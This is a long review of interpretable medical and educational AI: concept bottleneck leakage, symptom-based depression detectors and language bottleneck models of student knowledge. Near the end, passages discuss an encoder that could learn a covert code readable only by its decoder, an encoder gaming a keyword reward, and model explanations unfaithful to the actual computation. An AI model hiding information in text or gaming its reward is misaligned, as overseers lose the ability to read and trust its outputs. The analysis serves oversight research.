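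On Shapes3D, a set of artificial images of simple objects, the outputs of an ordinary concept bottleneck removed 18.1% of the uncertainty about the omitted floor and wall colours, and 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to naming the object's shape. On the bird photographs, the outputs removed only 3.8% of the uncertainty about omitted attributes, the same as for a network with no concept training. A hospital couldn't run this test on an attribute that nobody had labelled, so Almudévar and colleagues suggest substitute measures that need only the concept labels and the outputs.

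### Ways to reduce leakage and what they cost

One remedy is to pass only "present" or "absent" to the predictor, known as using hard concepts, so that it can't distinguish 0.60 from 0.51. This limits how much information can leak, but the encoder can still mark an irregular border as present because it has detected something else that suggests melanoma. Independent training also helps, because the predictor learns from the experts' yes-or-no labels and so can't learn to use extra information in the decimals.

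Moreau and colleagues instead add the square of the leakage score to the training error to penalize leakage. They also replace the last layer with learned curves, like those in the Kolmogorov-Arnold version of neural cognitive diagnosis (NeuralCD), to help the network use the concepts. They report a large drop in leakage, and the best balance between leakage and concept accuracy among the methods they compared. Their experiments included classifying news articles with pictures, for which they used similarity scores from other AI models as the "true" concepts, so any errors in those models also affect the leakage score.

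Almudévar and colleagues attribute leakage to the ordinary training objective, which requires each output to contain its finding but doesn't penalize it for containing other information. In the worst case, an output could encode the whole image and still predict its finding perfectly. They add a penalty that pulls each output towards a fixed value, 3 if the finding is present and −3 if it is absent. The outputs for the two lesions with irregular borders would both move towards 3, so the difference between them would shrink. The table shows the effect of the strongest penalty they tried.

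| Dataset | Leakage: ordinary bottleneck | Leakage: strong penalty | Accuracy: ordinary bottleneck | Accuracy: strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against the method, because it shows how much the ordinary model relied on information outside the named concepts. This is convincing for Shapes3D, where the named concepts evidently reveal little about an object's shape, but less so for CIFAR-10, where accuracy fell by three points although the measured leakage hardly changed. The penalty had little effect on how accurately the model predicted the concepts, and it made corrections more reliable. With ordinary bottlenecks, correcting many concepts sometimes increased the error.

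### Concept names without expert labels

To avoid paying for labels, many developers freeze an existing image network and train a small layer that turns its internal values into concept scores. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) found that such a model can predict well even if its concepts are meaningless. They replaced the concept scores with random mixtures of the network's internal values and still reached competitive accuracy on standard image benchmarks.

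For example, suppose the network has two internal values, 2 and 5. One random mixture adds three times the first value to the second, which gives 11. Another subtracts twice the second from the first, which gives −8. Anyone who knows the mixing rules can solve for 2 and 5, so the final classifier can recover all the information in the original values. Naming the mixtures "irregular border" and "blue-white veil" wouldn't change the predictions.

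Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if its scores match the real concepts in the images the model will be used on, which differs from Jacovi and Goldberg's sense of the word. Even without leakage, a layer can be unfaithful in this sense because it learned the concepts from a different kind of image. A layer that learned "irregular border" from ordinary photographs might misjudge magnified ones. Schmalwasser and colleagues propose training a simple classifier to distinguish the images used to learn the concepts from those the model will be used on. The more easily it can do this, the larger the errors a developer should expect.

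The other cause is consistent mistakes in labels from a vision-language model. Random mistakes can cancel out over many images, but a model that reports clouds whenever it detects sky will teach the concept layer to do the same. The dermoscopy system takes its findings directly from a vision-language model, so a consistent error, such as reporting an irregular border for every dark lesion, would become an input to the diagnosis.

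### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga objects to removing all leakage because lists of findings are usually incomplete, and a model limited to them may be too inaccurate to be useful. He proposes that leakage is benign when two conditions hold. The first, sufficiency, is that the extra information covers everything relevant to the diagnosis that the findings miss. The second, localisation, is that the information about each finding stays in the part of the model that a clinician changes when correcting that finding.

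To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective:

ordinary training error + λ × diagnosis error after correcting every finding.

The network then has to make good use of correct findings while drawing on other information for the rest.

He tested the idea on the bird photographs with only 22 named concepts. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.61% of the birds. A hybrid that also had 500 unnamed values identified 73.31%, and it predicted the named concepts almost as accurately as the bottleneck did. He then compared the five inputs with the largest weights for each species in the two models. On average, the models shared 4.31 of the five, close to the 4.45 that two separately trained bottlenecks shared. Without the added term, they shared only 2.01.

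This is good evidence that the hybrid uses the named concepts much as the stricter model does. But 500 small weights can have a large combined effect, and much of the 26-point gain in accuracy must come from the unnamed values. A dermatologist who checked every finding in the hybrid would still have checked only part of what produced the diagnosis.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of findings is incomplete, it can't fully explain the predictions of even a model without leakage. This seems to confuse explaining the disease with explaining the model's decision. If the predictor receives only yes-or-no findings, those findings account completely for its decision, even when they are too few to diagnose the disease well. An auditor who had to establish that a melanoma model's decisions didn't depend on which clinic took the picture would have good reason to prefer a model without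 leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate concern but considers them a problem of neural networks in general.

Some medical designs give the final classifier the network's ordinary image features directly, along with its concept scores. Hu, Lai and colleagues (2025) do this in *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* to improve accuracy. A bottleneck with automatically labelled concepts classified 93.61% of HAM10000 images correctly, compared with 99.13% for a network without a bottleneck. Correcting a concept in their design does not change the image features. They also found that slight noise in an image could change which concepts ranked highest, so they added a noise-removal step to make the explanations more stable.

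The two sides of the dispute are closer than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, adding one separate variable for the missing information and keeping the named ones strict. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid already keeps its unnamed values separate. A system built this way could show the clinician how much of a diagnosis came from the unnamed part, so the clinician would at least know when checking the findings isn't enough.

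### When correcting one finding makes the diagnosis worse

Espinosa Zarlenga's training term covers the case where every finding is correct, but a busy clinician may correct only one or two. Suppose the same three-finding formula is applied to a melanoma with an irregular border, an atypical network and no veil. The encoder misses the border and wrongly reports a veil, so it outputs 0, 1 and 1. The two errors partly cancel, and the formula gives a 73% chance of melanoma. If the clinician corrects only the veil, the chance falls to 18% and the system misses the cancer. Correcting the border too raises the chance to 62%.

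The problem in that example can occur without leakage, but leakage can also cause it. Training may have adjusted the unnamed values to compensate for the encoder's usual mistakes, and they would still compensate for a mistake after a clinician had corrected it. A teacher who corrected a question's difficulty in Deep-IRT faced the same problem.

In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied how often corrections increase a model's average error. They proved that his two conditions don't prevent this, because corrections can do any amount of harm even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly.

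They then trained models on 80 sets of 50 bird attributes and corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. Without special training, the average error was higher after all the corrections than before any. Espinosa Zarlenga's term removed that problem, but the average error still rose above its starting level at some point in 91.2% of the orders. Corrections tended to do more harm when the attributes left out more of the information needed to identify the species.

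Verghese and colleagues propose a further penalty. During training, they pick a random set of findings that are already correct, correct one more and penalise the network if its error goes up. This penalty reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4% and shrank the worst increases in error by more than 90% on average. Accuracy stayed at about 78%.

So in about half the orders, there was still a point at which the overseer would have done better to change nothing. The random orders may not resemble clinical use, since a dermatologist would start with the findings that look wrong. A developer could test the orders clinicians use by recording which findings they correct first.

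### A lung-nodule model with an exact guarantee

A clinician may also want to know which part of an image a finding came from. *Certified, Not Explained* (Parveen and Zia, 2026) presents a concept bottleneck for lung nodules, small growths visible on CT scans, that gives an exact but limited answer. It predicts six properties that radiologists had rated: spiculation (spikes around the edge), margin, sphericity, lobulation, subtlety and texture. A simple formula turns the six values into a probability of malignancy. The diagnosis used as ground truth was also a radiologists' rating, so the model predicts how suspicious a nodule looks to radiologists, which might not match a biopsy result.

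The model divides a picture of the nodule into 64 patches, and a gate assigns each patch a value from 0 to 1. A patch with a value of 0 is closed, and about two-thirds of patches are closed in a typical image. A closed patch could still affect the output, because the network mixes neighbouring patches and passes information along the sequence in both directions. Parveen and Zia proved that their model prevents this if it blanks closed patches before the first mixing step and gives them no weight when it calculates the six properties.

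They checked the proof on 15 trained models by replacing the closed patches with extreme noise or air while holding the gates fixed. The predictions did not change at all in any model. When they removed the blanking step, the predictions changed in all 15. The guarantee does not require a gate on the network's "step size", which other researchers often treat as the mechanism that selects patches.

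The guarantee applies only while the gates stay fixed, and the gates depend on the image. In an earlier version of the model, filling the closed patches with air and recalculating the gates opened all of those patches and changed the predicted properties. A radiologist can therefore trust that the contents of a closed patch had no further influence after its gate closed, but can't assume that the model would have been unaffected by different contents in the same place.

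The gates had almost no effect on accuracy. Across 764 nodules, the AUC was 0.8425 with them and 0.8428 without them, even though the gated model was also trained on nodule outlines for half the training patients. An ordinary image network with no bottleneck reached 0.9079.

The model's values for the six properties are much less reliable than the guarantee. Their average rank correlation with the radiologists' ratings was only 0.404, while bottlenecks with two other kinds of encoder reached about 0.51. When a radiologist sees a high value for spiculation, that value is therefore only loosely related to how colleagues would rate the same nodule.

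The pattern of open patches doesn't explain the properties either. Parveen and Zia retrained the model after shuffling the property and malignancy labels, which made its predictions no better than chance. Yet its gates were as similar to the original model's (0.993) as two normally trained models' gates were to each other (0.992). The gates show where the nodule is, which the model learned from the outlines, but almost nothing about why it looks spiculated.

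Parveen and Zia also found a fault in a common leakage measure, the Oracle Impurity Score. It tests how well the features behind one property predict the other properties, but more than half of the squared score came from how accurately the features predicted their own property. Once they separated the two, the final model's features predicted other properties about as well as the natural correlations between the radiologists' ratings would imply. This result covers only leakage between properties, so the features could still leak the diagnosis.

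The effect of corrections gives some reason to suspect leaked information. Replacing predicted properties with the radiologists' ratings, in random order, raised the average AUC to 0.893 after five replacements, but it fell to 0.890 after the sixth. The AUC improved at every step in only 7 of the 15 models. All three models tested on one particular fifth of the nodules did better with their own predicted properties than with the radiologists' ratings (for one model, an AUC of 0.876 versus 0.856). Leaked information would produce this pattern, but so would unusual ratings of those nodules, and Parveen and Zia do not settle on a cause. A second set of ratings from other radiologists could help distinguish the two explanations.

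## Detecting depression through the items of a questionnaire

Clinicians usually have to ask about the symptoms of depression, and questionnaires turn the answers into numbers. Some AI systems use a questionnaire's items as their named quantities. Restricting a text model to these items can make it more reliable on new data, but how much it helps depends on the training data. The item scores are also rougher measurements than their clinical names suggest.

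The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) asks how often in the past two weeks a person has had each of nine problems: little interest or pleasure, low mood, poor or excessive sleep, tiredness, appetite changes, feeling like a failure, trouble concentrating, slowed or restless movement, and thoughts of death or self-harm. Each answer scores from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), so the total ranges from 0 to 27. A total of 10 or more is a common cut-off for moderate depression. The shorter PHQ-8 leaves out the question about death and self-harm.

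*Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) cites evidence that people who start out more depressed are more likely to stop filling in the PHQ-9. The remaining scores then make patients seem to improve more than they did. Estimating the items from what people already write or say could avoid this problem.

### A detector limited to nine symptoms

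Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, built a system to detect depression in users of the discussion site Reddit. The first part of the system gives every post nine scores, one for each PHQ-9 symptom. The second part uses the scores of a user's first 400 posts, in chronological order, to classify the user as depressed or not.

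Nobody had labelled enough posts by symptom to train the first part, so Nguyen and colleagues wrote between 70 and 145 text patterns for each symptom, such as "can't sleep". They used matching posts, mostly from 127 mental-health forums, as positive examples. They filtered out four common kinds of false match: cheerful posts, hypothetical ones, negated ones and posts about somebody else. The negative examples included posts that mentioned sleep without matching a pattern, and positive examples with "I" changed to "she". They then trained nine small networks to detect the symptoms from the output of BERT, an early language model from Google.

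Nguyen and colleagues froze these detectors before training the second part on users' depression labels. This resembles sequential training of a concept bottleneck, and the freezing prevents the second part's training from turning the "sleep" score into a general depression score. The final decision depends only on the nine scores for each post, although their exact values can still leak other information.

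To find out what the restriction does, they compared it with looser and stricter designs:

- The strictest version counts pattern matches and flags a user whose count passes a threshold.
- The main version uses the nine symptom scores.
- A looser version replaces each score with five intermediate values from the same detector, which have no names of their own.
- Another adds a tenth, unnamed score to the nine. This free neuron learns whatever helps to predict depression.
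- The unconstrained version passes BERT's output straight to the second part.

### When the restriction helps on new data

The researchers used three Reddit datasets with different criteria for depression. In TRT, the depressed users come from a depression forum and the others from AskReddit, a forum for general questions. In RSDD and eRisk, the depressed users are those who stated that they have a diagnosis. The researchers trained each model on one dataset and tested it on all three.

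The comparison uses AUC and F1. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged users who are depressed, with recall, the share of depressed users whom the system flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a dataset contains 100 depressed users and a system flags 80 people, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.60 and its F1 is 0.67. Low precision or low recall pulls F1 down. Each cell in the table gives AUC first and F1 second.

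| Trained on | Tested on | Nine symptom scores | Scores plus free neuron | Unconstrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | TRT | 0.92 / 0.64 | 0.95 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.82 |
| TRT | eRisk | 0.85 / 0.41 | 0.80 / 0.40 | 0.84 / 0.15 |
| TRT | RSDD | 0.78 / 0.35 | 0.59 / 0.21 | 0.66 / 0.22 |
| RSDD | RSDD | 0.85 / 0.47 | 0.86 / 0.55 | 0.86 / 0.53 |
| RSDD | eRisk | 0.80 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.49 | 0.84 / 0.44 |
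| RSDD | TRT | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.82 / 0.49 | 0.82 / 0.47 |
| eRisk | eRisk | 0.87 / 0.54 | 0.94 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.71 |
| eRisk | RSDD | 0.81 / 0.38 | 0.79 / 0.35 | 0.81 / 0.36 |
| eRisk | TRT | 0.90 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.54 | 0.83 / 0.50 |

The models trained on TRT show the trade-off most clearly. On TRT itself, the unconstrained model had an F1 of 0.82, against 0.64 for the symptom model. On the other two datasets, its F1 fell to 0.15 and 0.22, while the symptom model scored 0.41 and 0.35. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that TRT offers a shortcut, because a model can separate its two groups by the topics and style of AskReddit without learning anything about depression. This fails when the comparison group comes from elsewhere. The symptom scores carry much less information about topic and style, so the second part of the symptom model is less likely to learn the shortcut.

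The drop to 0.15 exaggerates the damage, though. F1 depends on the cut-off for flagging a user, which Nguyen and colleagues fixed at 0.5 because they could not safely adjust it for a new dataset. AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off, and on eRisk the two models' AUCs were almost equal (0.84 and 0.85). The unconstrained model still ranked users about as well as the other model, so a clinic with some labelled local data might recover much of the lost F1 by moving the cut-off. On RSDD, the AUC of 0.66 against 0.78 shows a loss of ranking ability that changing the cut-off would not fix.

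The free neuron, one unnamed value alongside the nine named ones, did the most harm on RSDD. It cut AUC there from 0.78 to 0.59, below even the unconstrained model, and so removed the benefit of the restriction. On TRT, it raised F1 from 0.64 to 0.79.

Neither result holds for every training set. Models trained on RSDD gained no advantage from the symptom scores on new data, and the free neuron slightly improved their F1 on both of the other datasets. For models trained on eRisk, the symptom scores helped clearly on TRT but hardly at all on RSDD. A likely reason is that RSDD contains fewer shortcuts, since its creators matched the comparison users to the depressed ones and removed posts from mental-health forums. The restriction seems to protect against shortcuts in the training data, so it can't help much when there are few of them.

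The version with five values per symptom transferred best overall. Its F1 was significantly higher than the unconstrained model's in five of the six transfers and tied in the sixth. But a clinician would have to interpret 45 unnamed numbers for each post. Counting patterns, though crude, did surprisingly well. With its threshold set on TRT, it reached an F1 of 0.38 on eRisk and 0.35 on RSDD, close to the trained symptom detectors, and anyone can check the count by hand.

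### Whether the scores measure symptoms

A high "sleep" score means a post resembles posts containing certain phrases about sleep. To test the detectors against human judgement, annotators labelled 900 posts, 100 for each symptom. The detectors' F1 scores ranged from 0.54 for loss of interest to 0.87 for eating. Many errors came from ordinary uses of symptom language, such as someone losing interest in a former partner.

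The weaker results are worse than they look. Of the 100 test posts for loss of interest, 75 showed the symptom. If Nguyen and colleagues calculated F1 for the positive class, as they did for depression, a detector that answered "yes" to every post would have scored 0.86. The same rule would also have beaten the detectors for low mood (0.73 against 0.64) and sleep (0.81 against 0.64). The researchers made the test difficult on purpose by selecting posts that contained words close to the patterns. Even so, a clinician who saw a high score for one of these symptoms would need to read the post.

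The second part also combines the symptoms differently from the PHQ-9, which gives every item the same weight. Removing the self-harm score lowered F1 by 0.17, while removing the sleep score lowered it by 0.04. Nguyen and colleagues tried adding up scores within two-week windows, as the questionnaire does, but this worked less well because many windows contained too few posts. They describe no rule like the positive weights in neural cognitive diagnosis (NeuralCD), so a higher symptom score could in principle make the model less likely to predict depression.

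Depression detectors that aren't constrained to use symptoms can become less confident that a writer is depressed when a symptom is added to the text. Novikova and Shkaruta (2022), in *DECK*, tested for this by adding sentences about PHQ-9 symptoms to existing texts. They counted a failure if the model's confidence that the writer was depressed dropped noticeably. With statements such as "I wish I were dead", one BERT-type model failed in 22% to 27% of cases, depending on the dataset. Adding symptom-specific examples to the training data improved results on new datasets, so developers can gain some of the benefit of symptoms without building a symptom bottleneck into the model.

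#### Equal totals and different symptoms

Adding up item scores loses information, even when each score is accurate. One person might score 3 for sleep, tiredness, appetite and concentration, and another might score 3 for interest, mood, self-worth and thoughts of death. Both total 12 and get the same screening result, but the second person needs an urgent conversation about suicide. Such differences are common. *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 3,703 patients with the same diagnosis had 1,030 different symptom profiles.

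Psychologists also disagree about how many things the PHQ-9 measures. They use factor analysis to look for a few underlying traits that could explain why answers to different items rise and fall together. In a one-factor model, all nine items reflect general depression. A two-factor model separates physical symptoms, such as tiredness, from symptoms of mood and thinking. A bifactor model keeps the general factor and adds the two narrower ones.

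In three German cohorts, *Bidimensional structure and measurement equivalence of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9* found that a single factor fitted worse than a two-factor or bifactor model, though the bifactor model had estimation problems in several groups. *Valid group comparisons can be made with the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9)* also found that two factors fitted better than one, but the two correlated between 0.967 and 0.988, making them almost indistinguishable. In a sample of Norwegian women, *Psychometric properties of the Norwegian version of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* found that one factor fitted best, though not very well.

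The strongest evidence against a separate physical factor comes from a study of Puerto Rican workers, *Review of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, which randomly assigned the items to two groups five times. The two-factor model fitted acceptably every time, so a good fit is weak evidence that a particular grouping is real. A system's "physical symptoms" score may therefore mostly measure general severity.

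#### The same symptom in different settings

All three of Nguyen and colleagues' datasets come from Reddit, so their transfer tests don't show how well the models would work on data from another source. Wang, Marchese and colleagues (2026) give some reason to expect that they would work less well in *Depressive symptoms are reflected differently across digital contexts*. Wang, Marchese and colleagues recorded the phone or computer use of 1,146 German adults for six months and asked them to complete the PHQ-9 every month.

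On phones, people with persistent moderate to severe symptoms spent more time on social media, messaging and entertainment than people with minimal symptoms. A larger share of their activity also took place between midnight and 6 a.m. (15% versus 11%). On computers, higher physical-symptom scores were associated with less time on news and shopping. A system that learned from phone data that depressed people are more active online could therefore misjudge someone's computer use.

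These relationships were weak. The behavioural measures and controls such as age and income together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in symptom scores. Only 272 participants supplied data from both devices, so differences between the people, rather than the devices, may explain some of the contrast. But the study suggests that developers need to recheck a symptom's signs in each setting, even if its definition stays the same.

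### Language models that predict the total

Newer systems use large language models, which can read a whole interview or life story without hand-written patterns. Moon, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained one, *DepressLLM*, on recordings in which 3,699 people in South Korea described one happy and one painful memory. The model predicts only the PHQ-9 total and has no separate values for the nine items.

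The model assigns a probability to every total from 0 to 27, and the system adds up the probabilities at or above a cut-off:

P(depression) = sum of the probabilities of all totals at or above the cut-off

confidence = 2 × |P(depression) − 0.5|.

If the totals from 5 upwards have a combined probability of 0.70, the system reports depression with a confidence of 0.40. With this cut-off of 5, which includes mild symptoms, AUC was 0.789. It rose to 0.904 for cases with a confidence above 0.95, but only about one person in nine had a score that high. A clinic could use the confidence score to decide which cases to review more closely, but with a threshold of 0.95 it would have to review most of them.

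One version of DepressLLM also writes an explanation and lists the phrases that supposedly influenced the prediction. The model writes the score first, so the explanation cannot have helped to produce it. If a clinician disagrees with what the explanation says about sleep, the model has no separate value for sleep that they can correct.

Two psychiatrists reviewed 16 cases in which this version was confident but disagreed with the person's own PHQ-9 score. Both agreed with the model in 12 cases, and they disagreed with each other in the other four. They found most explanations clinically appropriate, but noted that the model sometimes treated past hardship as current depression or gave too much weight to distress about a son's death. The review tests whether the explanations are plausible, but not whether the listed phrases caused the predictions. The psychiatrists may also have been more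 inclined to agree with the model because they could see its answer when they judged each case.

DepressLLM did much better on a public set of clinical interviews, with an AUC of 0.920 at the same cut-off. Moon and colleagues point out that people in those interviews often talk about symptoms directly. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters by giving 110 participants two interviews, one that asked about each symptom of depression and one that covered their life history. GPT-4 Turbo identified the symptoms with an F1 of 0.94 from the symptom interview and 0.52 from the life-history interview.

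That advantage disappeared when the researchers compared the model's severity estimates with a PHQ-9 that participants had filled in separately. The correlations were 0.53 for the symptom interview and 0.55 for the life history. An F1 of 0.94 therefore shows mainly that a language model can recognise the answer to a direct question. That result is good evidence that the model could check a clinician's scoring, but not that it can detect symptoms nobody has asked about.

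### Giving each symptom to a separate agent

Chen and Peng (2026), in *HiMA-MDD*, bring back the item scores. Their system reads a recorded interview and estimates the eight items of the PHQ-8 in three stages, all using the language model Qwen2.5-72B:

1. One agent links each question and answer to the symptoms it might concern.
2. Four specialist agents score the items. One handles interest and mood, another sleep, tiredness and appetite, a third self-worth, and the last concentration and movement.
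3. A final agent looks for unsupported or conflicting scores, can ask for one round of revision, and settles the eight scores.

The system then adds up the item scores, and a total of 10 or more counts as a positive screen. If the items are 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0, the total is 10. A clinician who lowers one of the 2s to 1 can see that the result becomes negative because the total drops to 9. The system also records the answers each specialist cited and any revisions. *Explainable Multimodal Depression Recognition in Clinical Interviews via PHQ-Aligned Symptom Summarization* (2025) describes a similar last step, after a language model has summarised the symptoms in text.

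HiMA-MDD correctly screened 45 of the 56 people in the test set, against 41 for a single direct prompt to the same language model and 42 for AgentMental, an earlier multi-agent system. Its macro-F1, the average of F1 for the depressed and non-depressed groups, was 0.78, compared with 0.65 and 0.75. On a second set of 35 interviews, it had the best macro-F1 (0.84) but the largest average error in the total score of the systems compared. A system can therefore screen people correctly even when its scores are inaccurate, and Chen and Peng's main results don't include accuracy on individual items.

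The division into four specialists follows one proposed grouping of the PHQ's symptoms, but Chen and Peng say they are not testing that grouping. Before the final check, macro-F1 was 0.733 with one agent, 0.750 with two, 0.744 with four and 0.728 with eight. With so few people, one changed result would shift macro-F1 by about 0.02, so these figures can't settle the dispute over the questionnaire's structure.

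Two features weaken the link between the symptom scores and the evidence for them. The first is a separate model that estimates depression from a person's voice. HiMA-MDD adds this estimate to the person's answers as a cue for scoring four items, including concentration. A person could get a higher concentration score because they sound depressed, which is a form of leakage. Chen and Peng describe the cue as auxiliary, and removing all voice information lowered macro-F1 only from 0.78 to 0.77.

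The second is an optional correction after the agents have finished. Eight regression models, fitted to data from 219 other participants, adjust the item scores using 376 features, such as the agents' confidence and the number of revisions. This raised the number of correct screening results from 45 to 47 and macro-F1 to 0.81. But the correction doesn't change the written record, so a clinician might read three answers supporting a 2 for sleep, then see a 1 in the final report with no reason for the change.

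Chen and Peng illustrate the record with one participant, whose final scores for mood and feelings of failure matched the questionnaire. They did not test whether the cited answers determined the scores. Readers can miss this omission in depression research because "faithfulness" is sometimes used in a different sense. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025), for example, uses it for agreement between a model's explanation and clinical reasoning, which is closer to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility.

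*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a stricter test, comparing the effect each piece of information has on a language model's answer with the effect that the model's explanation implies. On one medical question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations always mentioned the patient's vital signs, which had almost no effect on its answer. The same approach would suit HiMA-MDD. The participant in Chen and Peng's example scored 3 for depressed mood, and the record cites two answers, one of them about hitting "rock bottom". If the score stayed at 3 after someone removed both answers from the interview, the clinician would know that it depended on something else.

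## Using cognitive structure with large language models

The hybrids described so far make narrow decisions from a short list of quantities, such as nine symptoms or the skills in a maths course. A general language model can write about almost anything, so no short list could cover what its answers depend on. Researchers have tried replacing the list with a written summary, using a cognitive architecture to choose the action, and extending the list to tens of thousands of concepts. Each approach makes part of the decision easier to inspect, but much of it usually still happens inside a network that nobody can read.

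### A written summary as the bottleneck

A mastery score can't tell a teacher that a student adds well but forgets to carry. Berthon and van der Schaar (2025), in *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, therefore replace the scores with text. One language model, the encoder, reads a student's past questions and whether each answer was right, then writes a short summary of what the student knows. A second model, the decoder, receives only that summary and a new question:

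P(correct) = decoder(new question, summary).

This works like a concept bottleneck, but with a paragraph instead of the findings. Like neural cognitive diagnosis (NeuralCD), it treats knowledge as constant, so Berthon and van der Schaar limited their real data to answers from single sittings.

They tested the design on 2,000 simulated students and on real students, 623 from Eedi and 996 from XES3G5M, a Chinese mathematics dataset that they also used in English translation. Each simulated student had mastered some arithmetic skills but not others, and most had misconceptions, such as failing whenever a negative number appeared. The encoder read 50 answers from each simulated student or 30 from each real one, and the decoder predicted four more. In the table, AKT is a knowledge-tracing network that uses attention, and the trained decoder is a version of Google's Gemma 3. The language models'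 XES3G5M results are for the English version.

| Model | Simulated: accuracy | Eedi: accuracy | Eedi: AUC | XES3G5M: accuracy | XES3G5M: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as encoder and decoder | 0.87 | 0.68 | – | 0.76 | – |
| GPT-5 encoder, trained decoder | – | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| AKT | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
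| NeuralCD | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

Accuracy is a poor measure for the real students, who answered about 68% of the Eedi questions and 85% of the XES3G5M questions correctly. Simply predicting that every answer would be correct would match GPT-5's accuracy on Eedi and exceed it on XES3G5M. On AUC, which is more informative, the version with a trained decoder beat all the knowledge-tracing and diagnosis models on Eedi and came third on XES3G5M, behind NeuralCD and its extension KaNCD.

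The summary loses information. When the largest Gemma model predicted directly from a student's answers, its AUC was 0.94 on the simulated students and 0.76 on Eedi. When it predicted from a summary of those answers, its AUC fell to 0.85 and 0.67. Most of the difficulty is in writing the summary. GPT-4o predicted 98% of answers correctly from a perfect description of each simulated student, compared with 80% from its own summaries.

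Even an imperfect summary can be more useful to a teacher than a score. One simulated student had mastered subtraction but failed with negative numbers and with any calculation involving 6. NeuralCD scored the student's mastery of subtraction at 0.53, without indicating why. A trained encoder's summary listed trouble with negative results and with multiplication by 6 or 7. The summary was wrong about 7, and the trouble with 6 was not limited to multiplication, but a teacher could check both points in a few minutes.

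A teacher can also edit the text. To test this, Berthon and van der Schaar removed every question on one of the four arithmetic skills from the simulated students' records, then added a sentence to the summary about whether the student had mastered that skill. Adding the sentence raised accuracy from 0.749 to 0.791. If a quarter of the test questions concerned the missing skill and the other predictions stayed the same, accuracy on those questions rose by about 17 percentage points. But the added sentence was always true and supplied information missing from the records. An overseer will often want to contradict something the encoder wrote, and this experiment doesn't show whether the decoder would follow the correction or the rest of the summary.

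### Whether people and models read the same summary

In this design, the decoder learns about the student only from the text, but a person and a model may take different information from the same paragraph. GPT-5 described one simulated student as strong in basic addition, then listed four sums the student had missed: 3 + 8, 8 + 12, 6 + 15 and 15 + 8. All four require carrying, which the student misunderstood. A teacher who skimmed the paragraph would conclude that the student could add, while the decoder could use the list to predict a mistake on 7 + 9.

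Training could widen this gap. To train an encoder, Berthon and van der Schaar had it write five summaries for each student and scored each summary by how many of 20 new answers the decoder predicted correctly. If the scores were 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16, training would make the last two summaries more likely and the first two less likely. The score doesn't depend on whether a teacher can understand the text. If the phrase "solid foundation" happened to raise the decoder's estimate of a student by the right amount, the encoder could learn to use it as a signal, whatever it means to a teacher, which would be a form of leakage through words instead of decimals.

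Three features of the design limit the risk. The decoder stayed frozen while the encoder trained, so training could not produce a private code between the two. Training also penalised the encoder for moving far from its original writing style, and the summaries were short. But when Berthon and van der Schaar trained the decoder instead, it could learn what GPT-5's habitual phrases tend to predict, much as the predictor in a concept bottleneck can learn to use leaked information.

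Some evidence suggests that the untrained encoder's summaries have a meaning that different models share. GPT-4o's summaries led to 81% accuracy when GPT-4o read them, 82% when the smaller GPT-4o mini read them and 80% when a Gemma model did. A code that only GPT-4o could read would not have worked for the other two. Still, nobody had trained this encoder to raise accuracy, so it was unlikely to develop a code, and all the readers were language models, not people.

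GPT-5, rather than a teacher, also graded the summaries. Training improved its grades for how well they described which skills students had mastered, but did not significantly change the share of misconceptions they identified. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded an encoder for using the word "misconception", so even the sentence "The student has no misconceptions" would have earned the reward. The share of summaries containing the word rose from under 80% to over 95%.

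Two further tests would be more convincing. One is to paraphrase the summaries and see whether the decoder's accuracy falls. The other is to have experienced teachers predict students' answers from the same summaries. If the decoder did much better than the teachers, it might be using something in the text that they could not see.

### How a summary differs from a model's own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this does not provide the same kind of safeguard. The model still has access to the original question when it answers, so the answer need not depend on the reasoning. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) notes that ordinary training does not tie the written reasoning to the computation behind the answer, and cites several earlier studies in support.

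In *Walk the Talk?*, Claude's explanations cited vital signs that barely affected its answer. A doctor who knew that the vital signs were wrong might dismiss the model's advice for no good reason. In a language bottleneck model, the decoder receives a written summary instead of the student's record, so deleting the summary's sentence about subtraction removes that information unless another sentence repeats it.

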